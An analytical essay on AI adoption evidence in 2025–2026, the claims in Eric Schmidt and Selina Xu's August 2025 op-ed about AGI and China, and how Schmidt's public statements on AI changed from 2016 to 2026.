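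Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a forecast of imminent superintelligence by several writers, including Alexander. They warn that mixing the two may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They are right about anyone who asserts that both causal accounts are true, but inconsistency is less of a problem for someone who is unsure which is true and wants policies that would help in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves look for policies that both sides can support, and they consider this more important than agreeing on beliefs.

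### What firms did with AI in 2026

The best figures on American AI adoption come from a nationally representative survey of businesses that the U.S. Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later.

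These numbers aren't comparable with those from before November 2025. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the survey used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions". A company that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the apparent growth between the two series therefore comes from the change in wording.

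Adoption still grew quickly under the old wording. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, a rate at which it would double about every 16 months. Allen also compared the survey of firms with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. Both figures can be right because large firms employ many people and employees use chatbots their managers never bought.

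*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a one-off supplement to the Census survey to measure how far AI has spread within firms. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50 to 60%. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions. On Ding's theory, the number of functions matters because a general-purpose technology used only in sales isn't yet having general effects.

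Consultants at McKinsey found much higher adoption. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The respondents came from 97 nations, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. They also included hundreds of top executives. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the average firm, but it is more useful for comparing one year with the next, because McKinsey asked many of the same questions in 2025.

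The share of large organisations that were scaling AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in that year. Among smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%. The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes was also flat, at 37%. Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

Individual gains haven't shown up in earnings, perhaps because people overestimate how much time they save, competition passes the gains on to customers, or firms haven't yet reorganised their work. Tinkoff and colleagues favour the last explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest benefits said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, although firms that are good at reorganising may simply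 be better run overall. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it sells advice on how to reorganise.

### Much more code, slightly more software

The most informative study concerns programming, where AI has advanced furthest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used internal Microsoft data to help identify when each developer first used an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when that developer was less likely to be using AI undetected.

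The study covered three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete tasks on their own. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes to the code) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install).

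Most of the extra work therefore never reached users as finished software. Demirer and colleagues think people became the bottleneck, because someone still had to review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, each is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. At higher values, more of one can make up for less of the other.

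A simplified version of their model shows how severe a value of 0.25 is. Let *X* be the code that AI helps to write and *H* the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally. Output is then

(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. If the whole economy worked this way, the table above would greatly exaggerate what A gains from better models, and A might never catch B.

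The ceiling exists only while the work after coding still needs people. If AI could also review and release software reliably, *H* would grow along with *X* and the ceiling would disappear. The results across generations of tools offer a rough test of whether this is happening. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, so releases grew a quarter as much as commits. With all three kinds of tool, releases grew a sixth as much as commits. Better AI did produce more finished software, but the work after coding limited releases at least as much as before.

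Demirer and colleagues also checked four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where agents may help most. The researchers warn that the numbers may not apply outside programming.

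### The missing comparison with China

None of this shows whether China is adopting AI faster than the United States. The Census survey covers only American firms, and McKinsey's headline results combine respondents from all 97 nations.

Programming is again the closest thing to a common measure. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the United States, "a shrinking lead over other countries". The American figure is for the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That was before DeepSeek released R1 and before most developers had tried an agent.

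The method is better than asking people whether they use AI, because it measures what they produced and applies the same test everywhere. But GitHub gives a partial view of China, where developers can use domestic sites such as Gitee, and open-source programmers may have little in common with factory managers. Counting Chinese chatbot users wouldn't settle the matter either, because Allen's figures for American workers and American firms differ by more than a factor of two, so comparing Chinese users with American firms would be close to meaningless. The evidence that China is winning or losing on adoption is currently weak.

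### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI agents spread much faster than machines did. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to use electric motors properly, while a firm can subscribe to an AI model in an afternoon. Demirer and colleagues themselves call the speed of diffusion a distinguishing feature of generative AI.

The more serious problem for Ding is that a sufficiently capable agent would supply the skill he considers scarce. He explains a country's adoption of technology by how many engineers it can train. If a country could run a million copies of a good engineer, the quality of its technical colleges would matter much less and its supply of chips much more. The agents could rewrite a firm's old software and train its staff. If a firm's managers refused to change, new companies built around agents might put it out of business.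 Even critics of the hype see some movement in this direction. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors wrote in May 2026 of "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone on certain kinds of task for very long periods.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles lie mostly outside the technology. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which would hardly be necessary if the models could handle their own deployment. The McKinsey survey also gives some support to this view. Small organisations have the fewest engineers and so the most to gain from an artificial one, yet they made almost no progress in scaling agents in a year when agents improved a great deal. One respondent in five said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. More capable agents may not reduce those costs, because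 people give them longer jobs, which are more expensive to run.

This reply is convincing about the agents of 2026 but less so about superintelligence, because tools that still need human supervisors provide little evidence about a system that doesn't. A superintelligence could probably do most of the engineering and training that slows firms down now, but it couldn't give itself a medical licence or decide who is liable for its mistakes. A government that believed it was falling behind could change those rules, although the state of American air traffic control suggests that governments can be slow to change a system even when they know it needs changing.

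## The August 2025 op-ed, claim by claim

Schmidt and Xu made the argument for adoption to a general audience in a New York Times op-ed on 19 August 2025. The op-ed ran under at least two headlines, the one about obsessing over superhuman AI and another about Silicon Valley "drifting out of touch with the rest of America". Romero (2025) quoted the second nine days later in *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI*.

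Both headlines are blunter than the text, so readers can easily attribute claims to Schmidt and Xu that they didn't make. Romero described the op-ed and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as part of an effort by industry leaders to "erase AGI for good". He admitted he had only "breadcrumbs" of evidence, but put his chance of being right at 75 to 80%.

The op-ed is poor evidence for Romero's theory. In the passages that *NYTimes on AI* reproduces, Schmidt and Xu say it is uncertain "how soon" AGI can be achieved, which assumes that it may be possible. They also want uses of AI to advance as the frontier does, which would be odd advice if they wanted frontier research to stop.

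Their argument has five parts. First, nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Second, fixating on it alienates the public and leads companies to neglect tools they already have. Third, China cares far more about using AI than about surpassing humans with it. Fourth, careful use of existing models could already deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. Fifth, America should keep finding new uses as models improve. The fifth is a recommendation that almost nobody would dispute. The other four are factual claims, and some hold up better than others.

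### What the survey of researchers found

Schmidt and Xu cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that AGI might not be close. They wrote that more than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought "our current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough". AAAI (2025) published the survey in March with a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. Van der Weij wrote in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

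Schmidt and Xu got the number right but changed the wording. "Breakthrough" is vaguer than "AGI", although the context makes the meaning fairly clear. Leaving out "scaling" matters more. Scaling means building bigger versions of today's systems and training them with more data and computing power. A researcher who expected AGI to come from today's models plus one or two new ideas could honestly answer that scaling alone was unlikely to work. The op-ed's wording makes that researcher seem to reject current approaches altogether.

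The survey question didn't cover timing either. If current methods aren't enough, somebody might find the missing idea in two years or in fifty. The survey is therefore decent support for the op-ed's statement that science has "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence beyond ours, but it is little evidence about dates. "Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance at one in five could choose that answer, and a government would be foolish to ignore a one-in-five chance of something this important.

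Schmidt and Xu described the society's members as including some of the field's most respected researchers. That is true, but about 20% of the respondents were students. AAAI also reports that 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, while 19% worked in corporate research. The survey therefore mostly records the opinions of people outside the companies that build frontier models. They may know less than company researchers about unreleased systems, but they have less reason to hype them.

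The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions attracted similar shares, roughly 150 to 260 people answered them. These people weren't a random sample, because they volunteered for the survey and then, perhaps, for the topic. If they had been, even 150 would be enough to establish a majority, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

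Other results from the same survey fit the op-ed better than the one Schmidt and Xu picked. Van der Weij notes that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that most respondents still didn't want to halt the pursuit of AGI. Together, these results are close to Schmidt and Xu's recommendation to stop fixating on AGI without giving up on it. The match isn't perfect, because a system with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits isn't necessarily one that many people use.

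### How the claim about timing has aged

Some of the technical pessimism in the survey report looks dated. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel saw in current systems, which struggled with long-term planning, couldn't keep learning after training, and lacked a structured memory of past events. The criticism about planning is the most dated. By May 2026, even Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not AI enthusiasts, accepted that agents could work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

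The op-ed's description of AI is also out of date. Schmidt and Xu wrote that AI could write code "at the level of a junior developer" and reported a concern that its exponential growth might falter. It showed little sign of faltering over the following year. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described the role of coding agents in AI engineering as crucial, which suggests that the agents had passed the level of a junior developer.

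Schmidt and Xu's actual claim, that the date of AGI is uncertain, still holds. Forecasts still vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that the 2023 survey's median date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey from 2022. The answers also depend heavily on the question. The median moved by more than 69 years when researchers considered the automation of labour instead of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The review adds that experts have no track record on AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are.

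Part of the uncertainty is about what "AGI" means. Romero contrasts OpenAI's public definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with one it shared privately with Microsoft, an AI that can make $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either standard without meeting the other. Rendall and colleagues note that a few people think AGI is already here, and cite a 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, who think the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI is clear.

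This makes the op-ed's first claim safe but not very informative. A writer could have called AGI's arrival uncertain in 2023 and still could now, because some experts will always use a stricter definition than others. Uncertainty is also a weak reason to care less about AGI, because AGI might arrive much later than companies expect but might also arrive before governments are ready for it.

### What chasing AGI costs

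Schmidt and Xu wrote that the industry's approach was to "build at all cost", and they cited figures to support this. Data centres could cost more than $100 billion. Meta was offering some researchers signing bonuses of over $100 million, and Elon Musk's company xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected the cost of training a leading model to reach $10 billion or even $100 billion within two years.

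These figures show that the companies were spending heavily, but not that they were "solely fixated" on AGI. A data centre that trains a new model can also run existing ones for millions of customers, and companies that sell AI to hospitals and manufacturers also want good researchers. To support "solely", Schmidt and Xu would have needed to show how the companies divided the money between developing new models and helping people use existing ones. I doubt any outsider could have given that split in 2025, since the same hardware serves both purposes.

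CSET said its own research supported this part of the op-ed, but its analysts criticized America's concentration on large language models. In their view, it distracts companies from both practical applications and other routes to AGI. Schmidt and Xu objected mainly to the goal of AGI, while CSET also objected to the method. A company could give up on AGI and still work only on language models, or put all its money into brain-inspired AI and have nothing useful to sell for a decade.

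The blogger who excerpted the op-ed in *NYTimes on AI* moved from one complaint to the other when he added, after the paragraph on the survey, that the commitment to machine learning deprives other kinds of research of resources. He may well be right, but that is an argument for funding different long-term research, which would not help a clinic that could use an existing model this year.

The claim about public opinion has the weakest support. Schmidt and Xu wrote that Chinese people are more optimistic about AI because companies there have built it into everyday products. They described families at the World AI Conference, with grandparents and small children gasping at demonstrations and chatting with humanoid robots. But people who take their children to an AI exhibition on a day off aren't a representative sample of the public. Even if the Chinese public is more optimistic, there could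 be other reasons. People who have lived through decades of fast growth may trust new technology more, and the press in China has less freedom to criticise it.

Schmidt and Xu hoped that wider use of today's AI would "start a flywheel of more public enthusiasm". That may happen where AI does something people want, such as explaining a medical result. But a worker who loses a job to an existing model won't become more enthusiastic just because the model falls short of AGI. Wider use could make the public friendlier to AI or angrier about it, depending on who benefits, and an op-ed about spreading AI quickly needed to address the possible anger.

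The evidence is better for the claim that existing models could already do much more good. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, workers' personal gains often failed to show up in earnings, which fits the idea that firms had capable tools but hadn't worked out how to use them. Schmidt and Xu also qualified the claim, writing that "many" benefits in science, education and health care were within reach, but that getting them would take "careful refinement".

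However, better models have delivered a good part of the gains since then. In the programming study by Demirer and colleagues, developers who used agents as well as autocomplete had three times the gain in releases of those who used only autocomplete. An industry that had settled for perfecting autocomplete would have missed most of that gain. The agents needed stronger models as well as better products, so the companies' obsession with the frontier helped produce some of the practical tools that Schmidt and Xu wanted people to use.

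### Whether China is after AGI

The op-ed's political case depends mostly on its claim about China. Schmidt and Xu wrote that China is "far less concerned with creating A.I. powerful enough to surpass humans". They pointed to AI in the superapp WeChat, in hospitals, in electric cars and in home appliances. Farmers were holding competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Alibaba's Quark had become the country's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it could help with medical diagnosis. A government programme, AI+, began in 2024 and aims to raise productivity by putting AI into every sector.

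These examples show that China is using AI, but they don't show that it is uninterested in AGI, because a country with several huge technology companies and a large state research budget can pursue both. AI+, a plan to spread AI through the economy, has the same limitation. It shows what officials want from ordinary firms, but not what they want from their best laboratories.

CSET made this objection in its reply to Schmidt and Shanahan. It agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society but gave no figures, and the available comparisons are too weak to settle the question. But it argued that China had "by no means de-emphasized" a state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. According to CSET, China is backing several approaches at once. Some laboratories, such as DeepSeek, build large models like the American ones. Others work on brain-inspired AI, hybrid systems that use brain-computer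 interfaces, or embodied AI.

Embodied AI complicates the op-ed's argument. Schmidt and Xu listed AI-equipped cars and household robots as signs that China was pursuing something more practical than AGI. But CSET names several leading Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, who think embodied AI is the approach most likely to produce an early form of AGI. They reason that a machine in the physical world gets a limitless supply of data, can learn from the results of its own actions, and can share what it learns with other machines. If they are right, every such car and robot might contribute to the search for AGI.

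The idea has support outside China too. In the AAAI survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. According to the chapter on the subject, text leaves out the everyday knowledge people assume they share, and a machine can acquire this knowledge only by interacting with the world. But only 31% of respondents chose this topic, presumably because they were already interested in it.

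It was also a long way from AGI in practice. The Humanoid Robot Games, with more than 280 teams from 16 countries, ended in Beijing two days before the op-ed appeared. A New York Times report, also excerpted in *NYTimes on AI*, described football-playing robots falling over like dominoes and a sprinting robot that knocked down a staff member. One robotics professor said such robots usually need a human operator and generally can't plan or reason.

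CSET's evidence is also incomplete. Scientists who say their approach leads to AGI may be describing national policy, or they may be seeking funding. The reply doesn't compare the Chinese state's spending on these programmes with its spending on adoption, and that comparison is needed to judge how much the state cares about AGI.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba alongside Meta among established companies that are explicitly aiming for superintelligence. It cites a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. Schmidt and Xu cited Alibaba's diagnostic app as an example of Chinese practicality. At least one of China's biggest technology companies was therefore pursuing both superintelligence and practical applications, much as Google and OpenAI do.

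### Pursuing AGI without racing for it

The op-ed's side also has a good case. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, has studied the narrative that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues broadly agreed, writing in October 2026 that China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", at least judging by its public words and actions. They also saw less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They thought some Americans who promote the race narrative probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and stand to gain from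 policies that help them compete. Rendall and colleagues compared this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts much of the reasoning behind the superintelligence-race framing but doubts that China is acting on it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

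Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, since a government that was racing might hide it. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued in March that satellites would easily spot an American crash programme, and a Chinese one would presumably be about as hard to conceal. A more serious problem is that a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or answering routine questions. China's public behaviour may also have begun to change after the op-ed appeared. Rendall and colleagues point readers to an NBC News report of October 2025 headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

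CSET and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be right, because a country can pursue a technology without racing for it. Racing means making serious sacrifices to get there first, such as diverting chips from other users, cutting back on safety work or shutting out foreign scientists. China could fund AGI research for decades without doing any of this. By the same standard, even the United States has raced only half-heartedly. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide the future would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware to catch up.

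Schmidt and Xu therefore had good evidence if they meant that Beijing wasn't visibly racing to superintelligence. But their phrase "far less concerned" makes a stronger claim. It poorly describes Alibaba and the scientists CSET cites, and it is still a guess about the Chinese state.

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing to build superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative of a race takes hold. Schmidt and Xu's op-ed could help ease tensions by telling Americans that China mostly wants better apps and appliances, although it still presents AI as a contest that the United States is in danger of losing. A contest over adoption is at least safer, because Washington would have no reason to sabotage a Chinese data centre if China put AI into its hospitals faster than America did.

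## What Schmidt said from 2016 to 2026, and which statements conflict

Schmidt went back and forth between the two arguments during 2025 and was still doing so in late 2026. In March 2025 he put his name to a paper on deterring superintelligence projects. In May he made the case for adoption, in July he again told audiences that superintelligence was coming fast, and in August he put his name to an op-ed against obsessing over AGI.

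### Four ways statements can differ

An author reverses position by contradicting an earlier claim or recommending the opposite policy. For example, someone who says in January that China leads the world in AI, and in June that China has never led, has reversed position. Saying in June only that China is behind may not be a reversal, because China could have lost the lead since January.

An author changes emphasis by putting a different claim first without denying the earlier one. For example, a health minister might talk about hospitals one year and vaccines the next without turning against hospitals.

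Someone who says "If AGI arrives, the country that builds it first will dominate" is making a conditional claim. He hasn't committed himself to a date for AGI, or even to its being possible, so he could say the next day that AGI is fifty years away without contradicting himself.

An author can also report a view without endorsing it. "My friends at the laboratories expect AGI in three years" is true if they do expect it, even if they are wrong. But speakers often go on to use the view they reported as a premise in their own argument, and listeners tend to forget who made the forecast.

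### From optimism to rivalry, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet and saw little to fear from AI. He and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, wrote in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016) that AI "only thrives in narrow, repetitive tasks". They thought doomsday scenarios deserved some consideration, but their excitement far outweighed their "hypothetical, long-term concerns". They wanted companies to share code openly and make sure people could interrupt an AI system when necessary. They treated progress in AI as a global effort and didn't mention a contest with China.

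At a security conference in February 2017, Schmidt said he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*, reported that Schmidt had once doubted that machine learning would scale up or become flexible enough for many kinds of task. A 2012 Google experiment, in which a neural network learned to recognise cats in YouTube images, changed his mind. According to Hackett, he still thought general AI was decades away.

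In November of that year he told a Washington think tank's summit that the United States would stay ahead of China for five years but that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race*. He complained that the US government had no clear AI strategy, spent too little on basic research and kept out talented foreigners.

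According to the same article, Schmidt said superintelligent AI would take several years. This seems to conflict with Hackett's report that Schmidt, nine months earlier, had put general AI decades away, because superintelligence should be harder to build. But both estimates are paraphrased, and the World Economic Forum took its account from another outlet, so they are poor evidence of a contradiction.

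Schmidt then spent several years on government policy. The commission he chaired delivered its final report in March 2021, and by June 2022 Congress had enacted 54 pieces of legislation the commission had written, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, Schmidt (2022) summarised one of the commission's main findings, that the algorithms advertisers use to analyse consumers could also help governments with espionage, coercion, disinformation, cyberattacks and potentially biological warfare.

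The 2022 essay contains early versions of both arguments Schmidt made in 2025. He warned that AI might find missile launchers and submarines that are currently hard to locate, which would undermine nuclear deterrence. The March 2025 paper uses the same example to explain how a country could gain a strategic monopoly. In 2022, though, he called some of these concerns "largely theoretical for now" and didn't connect them to superintelligence.

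He also worried about which country's technology people would use. Digital platforms become more valuable as more people join them, so a few tend to dominate. If those platforms were Chinese, he wrote, China could gain influence over American society and might threaten to withdraw a service in a crisis. This is very close to his later worry about the world relying on Chinese AI models, so he saw the importance of adoption before 2025.

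The essay is compatible with the March 2025 paper's plan for states to monitor each other's AI projects, although one passage seems to contradict it. In that passage, Schmidt wrote that trained AI systems are easy to copy and can run on fairly small machines, so verifying their absence is "difficult or impossible" with present technology. The later plan is mostly about spotting the enormous data centres that would train a superintelligence, and Schmidt had already said in 2022 that creating a sophisticated AI took substantial computing power.

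Also in 2022, Schmidt and Robert Work proposed a military strategy called "Offset-X" in The Atlantic. It aimed to restore the American military's technological superiority, according to Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022). At this stage Schmidt focused mainly on AI as a tool of competition between states, and had not yet presented superintelligence as the goal of that competition.

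### From Harvard to the August op-ed

Schmidt spoke about AGI at Harvard in November 2024. The Harvard Crimson reported that he thought it could act as an army of "AI scientists" and give the first country to build it "a very, very profound advantage". He said it mattered who was first because even a lead of a few months "can get amplified". This was a simple version of the superintelligence-race argument, made four months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

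That same month, he published the book *Genesis* with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and Henry Kissinger, who had died the year before. Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* quotes him describing "a new intelligence that rivals human intelligence" and warning that governments weren't ready for it. But he spent much of the conversation on benefits such as new drugs, better energy materials and a tutor for every child in the child's own language. Nine months later, he and Xu accused Silicon Valley of neglecting largely the same benefits.

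In April 2025, a month after *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt spoke at an event held by his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. He said that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and "don't have to listen to us anymore", according to Mukherjee (2025), in *AI won't need to take orders from humans soon*. He predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. But in the same conversation he said that scientists were in charge and AI was helping them, "which is the correct order".

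Schmidt's most confident prediction about AGI in print appeared in the Wall Street Journal. The piece said that AI able to match the world's top scientists was coming soon, "likely by the end of the decade", and that AGI could bring a "new renaissance". The political scientist Henry Farrell attributed it to Schmidt in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, written on the day the August op-ed came out, and dated it to "just a few months ago". Schmidt therefore promoted AGI in the Journal before he attacked the obsession with it in the op-ed, not later that month.

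In May 2025 Schmidt and Xu made the opposite case in a New York Times op-ed. In the version republished by DT Next, *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead*, they claimed that those who "adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest" have historically had the advantage. They wrote that China had gained an edge in manufacturing and selling new technology, and that its companies were winning users abroad by giving away their AI models. They imagined teenagers around the world hooked on Chinese AI companions, and businesses running on Chinese models.

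Two months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt was writing about the AI race as a contest for users. He and Xu wanted the world to choose America's "computing stack", meaning its algorithms, apps and hardware. They noted that Western dominance of the internet had helped America's digital economy reach $2.6 trillion by 2022, and said AI should have an even larger effect. The republished text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

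In July, Schmidt returned to superintelligence before a business audience at the RAISE Summit in Paris. He predicted it would arrive within a decade, according to Sadki in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. He said AI might behave like a business with network effects, in which a leader's advantage reinforces itself, and that a country falling behind might realise it would never catch up. That country would then have a reason to act before the leader reached superintelligence, which is the reasoning behind MAIM.

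Nine days after the Paris summit opened, Schmidt promoted an episode of the podcast Moonshots on LinkedIn. He wrote in the post that it was reasonable to expect "specialized AI savants in every field within five years", as Smith reported, and that superintelligence was "coming fast". A month later, he and Xu wrote in the New York Times that nobody knew how soon AGI could arrive.

### After the August op-ed

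At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Schmidt came close to saying that he had changed his mind about China, though not about AGI. According to Buntz (2025), in *‘Don’t screw it up’*, he said he had assumed that America and China were competing as equals in AI, but had since concluded that China was doing something different and was "applying it to everything". He said America had "better also be competing" in consumer apps and robots, and the word "also" implies that he still wanted it to compete for AGI. He warned that most of the world would end up using Chinese models, because China released the weights of its models and America mostly didn't.

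In his December essay for TIME, Schmidt supported his claim about Chinese adoption with an Edelman poll in which 60% of Chinese employees said they used AI at least weekly, against 37% of American workers. The poll is a better comparison than most because it covers the same behaviour in both countries, but it relies on self-reports. He also cited China's target of 90% AI integration across key sectors by 2030, which doesn't show how much AI is used now.

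Schmidt and Xu (2026) wrote about robots for TIME in March 2026, in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*. They reported that China accounted for over 80% of the world's humanoid robot installations in 2025 and more than half of its industrial robots. One Chinese company sold a small humanoid for as little as $1,400. They admitted that many of these robots couldn't reliably do skilled work, and that there was little agreement on when they would enter daily life. They still argued that whichever country put robots to work faster would collect more data, which would make its next robots more useful.

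In October 2026 Schmidt was making both arguments again. According to Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, he expected AI to eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", who spend their days coordinating others. In an interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he spoke of the birth of a non-human intelligence and said that companies and countries that failed to adapt would be left behind. He also described frontier models as obsolete within about five months of release, according to a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026).

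By late November he was reportedly saying that recursive self-improvement was "occurring now, this month", and that he couldn't keep up with it. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) is a weak source for this, because it passes on a social media post with a short clip and no place or date for his remarks. If the quotation is accurate, it is his strongest claim about self-improvement.

The table below compares his main texts on AI and his Paris talk.

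| Text or talk | When advanced AI arrives | Size of the prize | China's aim or likely response | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 essay with Thrun | No date; AI does narrow tasks | Freedom from menial work, for everyone | Not discussed | Share code, research safety |
| 2022 essay on great powers | No date | Large economic and strategic advantages | Build global platforms and shape technical standards | National strategy, limits on military AI |
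| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | No date, but perhaps soon | A strategic monopoly | Sabotage an American bid for sole control | Deterrence, nonproliferation, competitiveness |
| Wall Street Journal piece, before August 2025 | Likely by the end of the decade | A "new renaissance" | Not in the passages Farrell quotes | Not in the passages Farrell quotes |
| May 2025 op-ed with Xu | No date | Leadership in technology, and the markets that come with it | Spread cheap, free models worldwide | Get the world to use American technology |
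| Paris talk, July 2025 | Superintelligence within a decade | A lead that rivals may never close | A country that is behind might act first | Governments should prepare now |
| August 2025 op-ed with Xu | Uncertain | Many benefits already within reach | Use existing AI widely | Spread AI while the frontier advances |
| TIME essay, December 2025 | No date | AGI could shift the balance of power | Gain most through adoption | Compete on all fronts |
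| TIME article with Xu, March 2026 | No date | A robot workforce that never rests | Lead in AI-powered machines | Rebuild supply chains, support open models |

Most of these texts don't give a date for AGI or superintelligence. The predictions people associate with Schmidt come mainly from talks and interviews, where he often attributes them to somebody else.

### The San Francisco Consensus

Schmidt most often reports a view he calls the San Francisco Consensus. In Paris he said a group of people he works with, all in San Francisco, had "basically convinced themselves" that the entire world would change in two to six years, or three on average. They expected AI to master language, then carry out long tasks as an agent, then reason well enough to improve itself. Sadki notes that Schmidt originally used the name as a kind of inside joke.

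Schmidt called it a consensus because "it's true that we agree", but said it was "not necessarily true that the consensus is true". The organiser's summary of the talk, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, gives his personal estimate as about six years, twice the group's average.

It helps to convert these estimates into dates.

| Prediction | Whose estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| The entire world changes in two to six years, three on average | Schmidt's colleagues | Mid-2027 to mid-2031, with an average of mid-2028 |
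| The same, in about six years | Schmidt | Mid-2031 |
| AI savants in every field within five years | Schmidt | By mid-2030 |
| AI matches top scientists, likely by the end of the decade | Schmidt | Around 2030 |
| Superintelligence within a decade | Schmidt | By mid-2035 |

Schmidt's own dates are reasonably consistent. He expected extremely capable AI around 2030 and superintelligence by 2035 at the latest. His estimate of six years is at the long end of the group's range, so he broadly shares his colleagues' view, although the phrase "convinced themselves" suggests an outside observer.

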